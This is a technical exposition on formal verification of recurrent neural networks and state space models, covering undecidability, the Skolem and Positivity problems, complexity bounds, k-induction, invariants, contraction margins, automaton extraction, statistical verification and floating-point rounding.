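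The restriction to rational weights also matters, since Siegelmann and Sontag report that networks with arbitrary real weights can compute functions that no Turing machine can. A verifier could not read such a network, because a single weight may have infinitely many digits with no pattern.

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every network. It does not make any particular network unverifiable, and it gives no reason to expect that a trained pole-balancing agent behaves like a computer. Some networks are still very hard to verify. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and halt if it finds any. Fermat's Last Theorem states that there are none, so the network that simulates this program is safe. Any proof of its safety would also prove the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

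### Linear networks without input

The simulation depends on clipping. If a recurrent network has no activation function and no input, each hidden state is a fixed matrix times the previous one, and nobody knows whether the unbounded questions are decidable. For example, let

$$u' = 3u - 4v, \qquad v' = 4u + 3v$$

start at u = 1 and v = 0, with u as the output. The outputs are 1, 3, −7, −117, −527, −237 and so on. They follow a linear recurrence, a rule that computes each term as a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones:

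$$u_{t+1} = 6u_t - 25u_{t-1}$$

The order of the sequence is the number of earlier terms in the shortest such rule, here 2. A linear network with n hidden units produces a sequence of order at most n.

The Skolem Problem is to decide whether a given sequence ever reaches 0. In this example, each step rotates the state by about 53 degrees and makes it five times longer. The rotation never repeats a direction, so the state's direction comes arbitrarily close to the line u = 0. The output is still never 0, because 6u leaves the same remainder as u when divided by 5 and 25u is divisible by 5, so every term from the second onward leaves remainder 3. No argument of this kind is known to work for every sequence.

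The Positivity Problem is to decide whether every term of a linear recurrence is at least 0. Safety questions naturally take this form, because a requirement such as "the output never exceeds 100" means that 100 − u_t, which is also a linear recurrence, is never negative. In the example, the third term is negative.

The Skolem Problem has been open for almost a century. A theorem by Skolem, Mahler and Lech shows that a sequence has only finitely many zeros, unless it is 0 everywhere or the ratio of two different roots of its characteristic polynomial is a root of unity, meaning that some positive power of the ratio equals 1. But as *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) explains, all known proofs are ineffective. They show that the list of zeros is finite without giving a way to compute it, so they provide no rule for when a verifier can stop searching, even after a million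 steps without a zero.

Algorithms exist for sequences of order up to 4. In September 2026, *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* still listed the problem as open for order 5 and above. An algorithm for all orders is known only under a strengthened form of the Cramér–Granville conjecture, which concerns the gaps between prime numbers. That algorithm is impractical, and if the strengthened conjecture is false, it may never stop or may give a wrong answer.

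Positivity is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem. For an integer linear recurrence u_t, u_t² − 1 is also a linear recurrence, and it is never negative exactly when u_t is never 0, so a general algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem Problem. There has been more progress on Ultimate Positivity, which asks only whether all terms are non-negative from some point on. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) notes that Ouaknine and Worrell proved this decidable for simple sequences, those whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. An ultimately positive sequence can still have negative terms at early steps.

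Siegelmann and Sontag had already compared the three kinds of unit in 1992, asking whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0. With hard-threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, the question is decidable because the network has finitely many states. With saturated units it is undecidable. With linear units it appeared decidable to them, based on a widely held conjecture about Skolem's results, but this case remains open.

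## Forms of completeness that remain

No algorithm can answer every unbounded question about ReLU networks, because these networks can simulate a computer. A complete verifier can still exist for questions with restrictions on the length of the input, the precision of the numbers, the shape of the invariant, or how close the network may come to the limit it has to respect. Each restriction has a drawback, either in computing time or in what the answer covers.

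### Short inputs and short numbers in state space models

Alsmann and Lange worked out the cost of the first two restrictions for state space models, a type of recurrent network that some language models use instead of the more common transformer design. Each layer updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = G(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + u(x_t)$$

and a small feed-forward ReLU network then computes the layer's output from $h_t$ and $x_t$. The matrix G and the vector u depend only on the current input, so the update is linear in the hidden state. In a time-invariant model, G is the same for every input. In a diagonal model, G can change with the input but only scales each entry of the state separately.

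The inputs are words over a finite alphabet, and the question is whether the model accepts any word. Safety questions reduce to this one. To prove that a model rejects every text containing a suspicious symbol, a verifier checks whether the model accepts any such text.

The answers use four standard complexity classes. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if it can be solved with polynomial memory. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the exponential counterparts of NP and PSPACE. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" here if it also belongs to the class.

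| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| At most n symbols, n written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most n symbols, n written in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| A constant number of bits per value | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |
| b bits per value, b written in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| b bits per value, b written in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

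The number 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary notation but ten digits in binary. A short question can therefore be about very long words if its numbers are written in binary.

The first row follows from guessing a word and running the model on it. The problem is also NP-hard, because a fast verifier could quickly solve all puzzles such as choosing some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 so that they add up to 12. For this puzzle, a model can read the positions of the chosen numbers one at a time, adding up the numbers in one state entry and counting each position in another. It accepts if the total is 12 and no position occurs twice, so it accepts the word "1, 3".

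The PSPACE-hardness proof translates formulas of linear temporal logic into models that read a word from its end to its beginning. For "p until q", one state entry is updated by u' = p·u + q, where p and q are 1 if they hold at the current symbol and 0 otherwise. The product p·u needs a gate that depends on the input, so the proof does not cover time-invariant models, whose exact complexity is open. A small flaw in this update is that u grows to 100 if p and q both hold for 100 steps, and six bits cannot hold 100 unless the arithmetic stops at its largest value. Replacing p with "p and not q" keeps u at 0 or 1, so the result stands.

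Limiting the sequence length loses no generality if the system itself has a maximum length, as a language model with a fixed context window does. For a controller that runs indefinitely, a proof up to a fixed length leaves open whether the property holds at every later step.

### Finitely many hidden states

A model with L layers, d state entries per layer and b bits per entry has at most $2^{Ldb}$ hidden states. If it accepts a word with more than $2^{Ldb}$ symbols, it must pass through some state twice before the last symbol. Cutting out the symbols between the two visits leaves a shorter word that the model also accepts. Alsmann and Lange use this argument with a looser bound of $2^{2Ldb}$. A search can guess the word one symbol at a time and store only the current state and a counter, which explains the PSPACE results.

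The argument requires only that the next state depend on the current state and the next input, so it also covers LSTMs in fixed-width arithmetic. Eight 8-bit units have 2⁶⁴ states, or about 1.8·10¹⁹, which would take 585 years to visit at a billion states per second.

For such networks, k-induction becomes complete with the standard restriction to paths whose states are all different. This restriction is sound because a shortest path from the initial state to a bad state never repeats a state. At k = 2⁶⁴, no path of k + 1 different states exists, so the induction step succeeds automatically, and the base case has covered every state the network can reach.

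The k that a proof needs can be far smaller, but it depends on the precision. For example, the earlier network a' = ReLU(a), b' = ReLU(a + b) starts at 0, and no k proves b ≤ 1 over the real numbers. If the state entries are non-negative multiples of 1/64, b grows by at least 1/64 per step if it grows at all. The longest path that keeps b ≤ 1 and then breaks the limit therefore takes b through the 65 values from 0 to 1, so k = 66 gives a proof. With multiples of 1/2²³, the proof needs k = 8,388,610.

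Fixed-width arithmetic makes the network's state space finite, but not that of the system it controls. In pole balancing, for example, the cart's position and speed are real numbers, so the finiteness argument covers a closed loop only if the model of the controlled system also uses fixed-width numbers.

### Invariants of a fixed shape

The search for an inductive invariant becomes a finite problem once someone fixes the shape of the set. Take the earlier network a' = ReLU(b), b' = ReLU(0.5a + x), with x between 0 and 0.5, and the property a ≤ 1. The box in which a lies between 0 and A and b between 0 and B is an invariant exactly when

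$$B \le A \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5A + 0.5 \le B$$

Together with A ≤ 1, these constraints have only one solution, A = B = 1. A linear program thus finds the limit on b that the earlier proof by ordinary induction needed as a hint. If some weights are negative, the lower ends of the box need binary variables, and a mixed-integer program either finds a suitable box or shows that none exists.

A much more general result holds for ReLU networks when a fixed number of parameters describes the invariant's shape through polynomial inequalities, as for ellipsoids or regions with 20 flat sides. The claim that some choice of parameters gives an invariant without bad states can then be written using only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such claim, but its running time grows too fast for networks of useful size.

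Practical tools therefore answer narrower questions. RnnVerify's program for one recurrent layer is complete only for linear bounds up to a given horizon. The semidefinite programs for quadratic Lyapunov functions can fail to find a valid function if its proof requires a quadratic constraint outside the set they use.

A property can be true even when a search shows that no invariant of the chosen shape proves it. For example, if two accumulators u and v receive the same inputs, their states are always equal, so u never exceeds v by more than 1. But every box invariant is unbounded in both u and v, so it contains the state u = 5, v = 0, which violates this property. The region where u and v differ by at most 1 is an invariant, because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. A search over shapes that bound all sums and differences of two units would find it, but for n units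 these shapes have 2n² sides, compared with 2n for a box. With 128 units, they have 32,768 sides instead of 256. Larger families of shapes prove more properties, but some safe ReLU networks have no invariant with finitely many flat sides that proves them safe, so no sequence of such families proves every true property.

### A safety margin in a contracting network

For a contracting network, a verifier does not need an invariant shape if the property holds or fails by some margin. Let λ be the contraction rate, and let D be the greatest distance between any two reachable states, which is finite if the inputs are bounded. Suppose the set of allowed inputs is the same at every step. The property is that an output never exceeds a limit c, and the output's values at two states differ by at most the distance between those states.

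Unroll the network for k steps and let $m_k$ be the largest output found at any step up to k. For a longer run, the earlier argument about truncated networks applies: starting from the initial state and reading only the last k inputs changes the final state by at most λᵏD. The largest output M over all time therefore satisfies

$$m_k \;\le\; M \;\le\; m_k + \lambda^k D$$

The verifier can choose k so that λᵏD is below δ. If the network respects the limit by a margin of δ, then $m_k$ is at most c − δ, so the upper bound on M is below c, which proves the property. If some output exceeds the limit by δ, then $m_k$ is above c, and the solver has found a counterexample. If M is within δ of c, the verifier may prove only that the output never exceeds c + δ.

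For the leaky accumulator, λ is 0.5 and D is 2. With a margin of 0.1, five steps are enough, since 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. A limit of 1.9 fails because the state reaches 1.9375 within five steps, and a limit of 2.1 holds because the state can never exceed 1.9375 + 0.0625 = 2.

For D = 10, λᵏD falls below δ after this many steps:

| Rate λ | Steps for δ = 0.1 | Steps for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
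| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

A tenfold smaller margin adds a moderate number of steps, but a contraction rate ten times closer to 1 multiplies the number by about ten. With 64 units, 44 steps contain 2,816 ReLUs and 459 steps contain 29,376, which is probably too many for an exact solver unless most are stable. Slow contraction can also increase D. If the inputs alone can move the state by 1, D can be as large as 20 in the invariant ball at λ = 0.9 and 200 at λ = 0.99, which raises the number of steps for δ = 0.1 to 51 and 757.

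Like all methods based on contraction, this one excludes networks with permanent memory, and it applies to a closed loop only if the loop as a whole contracts. For networks with curved activation functions, the verifier can use half of the margin for unrolling and half for approximating the curves.

### Automata learned from a network

Statistical methods require neither contraction nor a fixed shape, but their guarantees are weaker. For networks that accept or reject words over a finite alphabet, one family of methods replaces the network with a finite automaton. Algorithms can compare two automata exactly, so the remaining uncertainty is how closely the automaton matches the network.

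Most of this work uses Dana Angluin's learning algorithm L*. The learner asks a teacher whether particular words belong to an unknown language and then proposes an automaton. The teacher either accepts the automaton or returns a word that it misclassifies. The network can answer the questions about single words, but checking a proposed automaton covers words of unbounded length, so the teacher has to approximate that check.

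*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) divides the space of hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell. The cells form a coarse automaton, which the method compares with the automaton proposed by the learner. If the two disagree, the method runs the network on a word they classify differently. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the word goes back to the learner. Otherwise, the method splits a cell. The proposed automaton misclassifies every word returned to the learner, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. In one test, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

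The method was good at finding faults. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached perfect accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Extraction soon produced "25.net", which the network accepts even though it has no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. However, the extraction failed on this network, because the proposed automaton grew to 134 states and still matched the training words little better than chance.

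Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, use extracted automata to label slightly edited words whose correct labels are unknown. The verifier then checks whether the network gives the same labels. The result is only as reliable as the automaton, whose quality they measure partly by how often its labels match its network's on test words.

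Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bring in the property from the start. A second automaton describes the words that the network may accept. Their method repeats two checks:

1. If the learned automaton accepts a forbidden word, the network reads that word. If the network accepts it too, the method reports a violation. Otherwise, the word corrects the learned automaton.
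2. If the learned automaton accepts no forbidden word, the method samples random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds none, it reports "property satisfied".

A reported violation is certain to be real. A result of "satisfied" means that, with confidence 1 − γ, a random word is wrongly accepted with probability below ε. The random words come from a process that stops with a fixed probability after each letter, so long words are rare. If that probability is 0.1, only 0.046% of the words have 73 letters or more. A network that wrongly accepted every forbidden word this long, but no shorter ones, would still meet the guarantee for ε = 0.05%, the value used in the experiments.

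They compared three methods on 30 LSTMs and 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes per run:

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of the violating word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Learn an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

The property-directed method missed at least 13 violations that sampling found. Given its average time, at most four of its runs can have hit the time limit, so it must have reported "satisfied" for at least nine networks that violate their specification. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, since the violating words can be rare.

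The speed comparison also favours the new method. The formula for its check initially requires about 17,000 sampled words, while the formula for sampling alone requires over 16 million. The 16 sampling runs that found nothing probably hit the time limit, which would account for 70 of the 92 seconds.

Short violations are easier to understand, and the learned automaton can show a pattern behind them. One network wrongly accepted the word abcee, whose first four letters form a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network accepted all the resulting words, which were also forbidden. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

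### What share of histories leads to a bad action

Automaton extraction requires a network with a finite input alphabet and a yes-or-no output. Marzari and Marchesini's RNN-ProVe applies to control policies instead. It estimates the share of plausible hidden states that lead to a bad action in one situation at a time, such as when a robot is in a particular grid cell next to an obstacle.

Most random hidden states never arise from a real history. During training, RNN-ProVe therefore records which hidden states occur in which situations and trains a classifier to recognise plausible pairs of situation and hidden state. It then samples random hidden states, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and runs the policy on each. The stated error ε is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty about that rate and the sampling error. If the classifier errs on 1% of its test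 data and the other two terms are each allowed to be 2%, the total error is 5%, and 99.9% confidence requires about 10,400 test cases and as many accepted hidden states.

Marzari and Marchesini tested robots in grids with obstacles and pairs of agents that push a box together. Their baseline bounds the network's outputs with relaxations and uses the same classifier. The table shows the estimated share of bad histories, with the stated error at 99% confidence:

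| Task | Hidden units | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43%, 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.00, 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01%, 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05, 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | stopped after 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61, 0.02 s | 4.94% |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% ± 1.76, 0.02 s | not tested |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% ± 2.12, 0.05 s | not tested |

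In the smallest grid, where an exact list of possible histories was available, the baseline gave 1.44%, so the classifier worked well. In the last three rows, the error is larger than the estimate, and a true share of 0% fits the result as well as 3% does.

The stated error may understate the share of accepted states that are impossible. In the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier had an error rate of 1.64% and accepted 12.7% of the sampled states. If all its errors were false acceptances, about 13% of the accepted states would be impossible. The theorem measures error as a fraction of the volume of the whole hidden-state space, where the same errors make up a much smaller share.

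The share also differs from the probability of failure in use, because it counts every accepted hidden state equally, though some arise constantly and others almost never. The classifier reflects only the histories that training produced, so the estimate does not cover situations that first occur after deployment.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Rounding can decide whether a property holds, but most of the proofs in the earlier sections ignore it. Over the real numbers, the leaky accumulator never reaches 2. In 32-bit arithmetic with a constant input of 1, the state after 24 steps is the largest representable number below 2. At step 25 the exact result lies halfway between that number and 2, and the standard rounding rule gives 2.

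Rounding can also create a bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 3 to 67,108,864 (2²⁶) returns 2²⁶. The accumulator therefore never exceeds 2²⁶, though in exact arithmetic it can grow without limit. With a constant input of 3, it reaches this bound in about 18 million steps.

Before 2026, the verification competition accepted a counterexample that met the specification within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the question being verified. If the leaky accumulator's inputs may exceed 1 by 0.0001, its state passes the limit of 2 at step 14, so one tool could prove that the limit holds while another received points for a counterexample.

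The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input but some on the output. If the reference run misses the required output by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against tools that reported a proof. For the leaky accumulator over 25 steps, however, the reference run would reach 2, so a tool with a correct proof over the real numbers would lose 150 points.

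One way to close the gap is to verify the program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 questions about neural-network code in C. One question concerns the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at the third representable number above 15.

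On average, the tools answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% wrongly, with a limit of 15 minutes per question. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Most of its correct answers were about single functions or layers.

The set includes 80 questions about small recurrent networks that run for one to four steps. CBMC answered 36 correctly and 24 wrongly, PeSCo answered two correctly, and the other six tools answered none. The networks' outputs never decrease when an input increases, so the questions are easy to answer with two runs, one with the lowest inputs and one with the highest, which give the full output range. The software verifiers do not use this property. Manino and colleagues expect progress from adding the linear bounds and branching of neural-network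 verifiers to software verifiers.

For contracting networks, a proof over the real numbers can carry over to the program if it leaves a margin for rounding error. The earlier bound for small input changes also applies to rounding, so if rounding moves the state by at most e at each step, the total error is at most e/(1 − λ). For the leaky accumulator in 32-bit arithmetic, e is 2⁻²⁴, so the total error is at most 2⁻²³, or about 0.0000001. A proof over the real numbers that the state stays at least that far below 2.1 therefore also shows that the program's state stays below 2.1.
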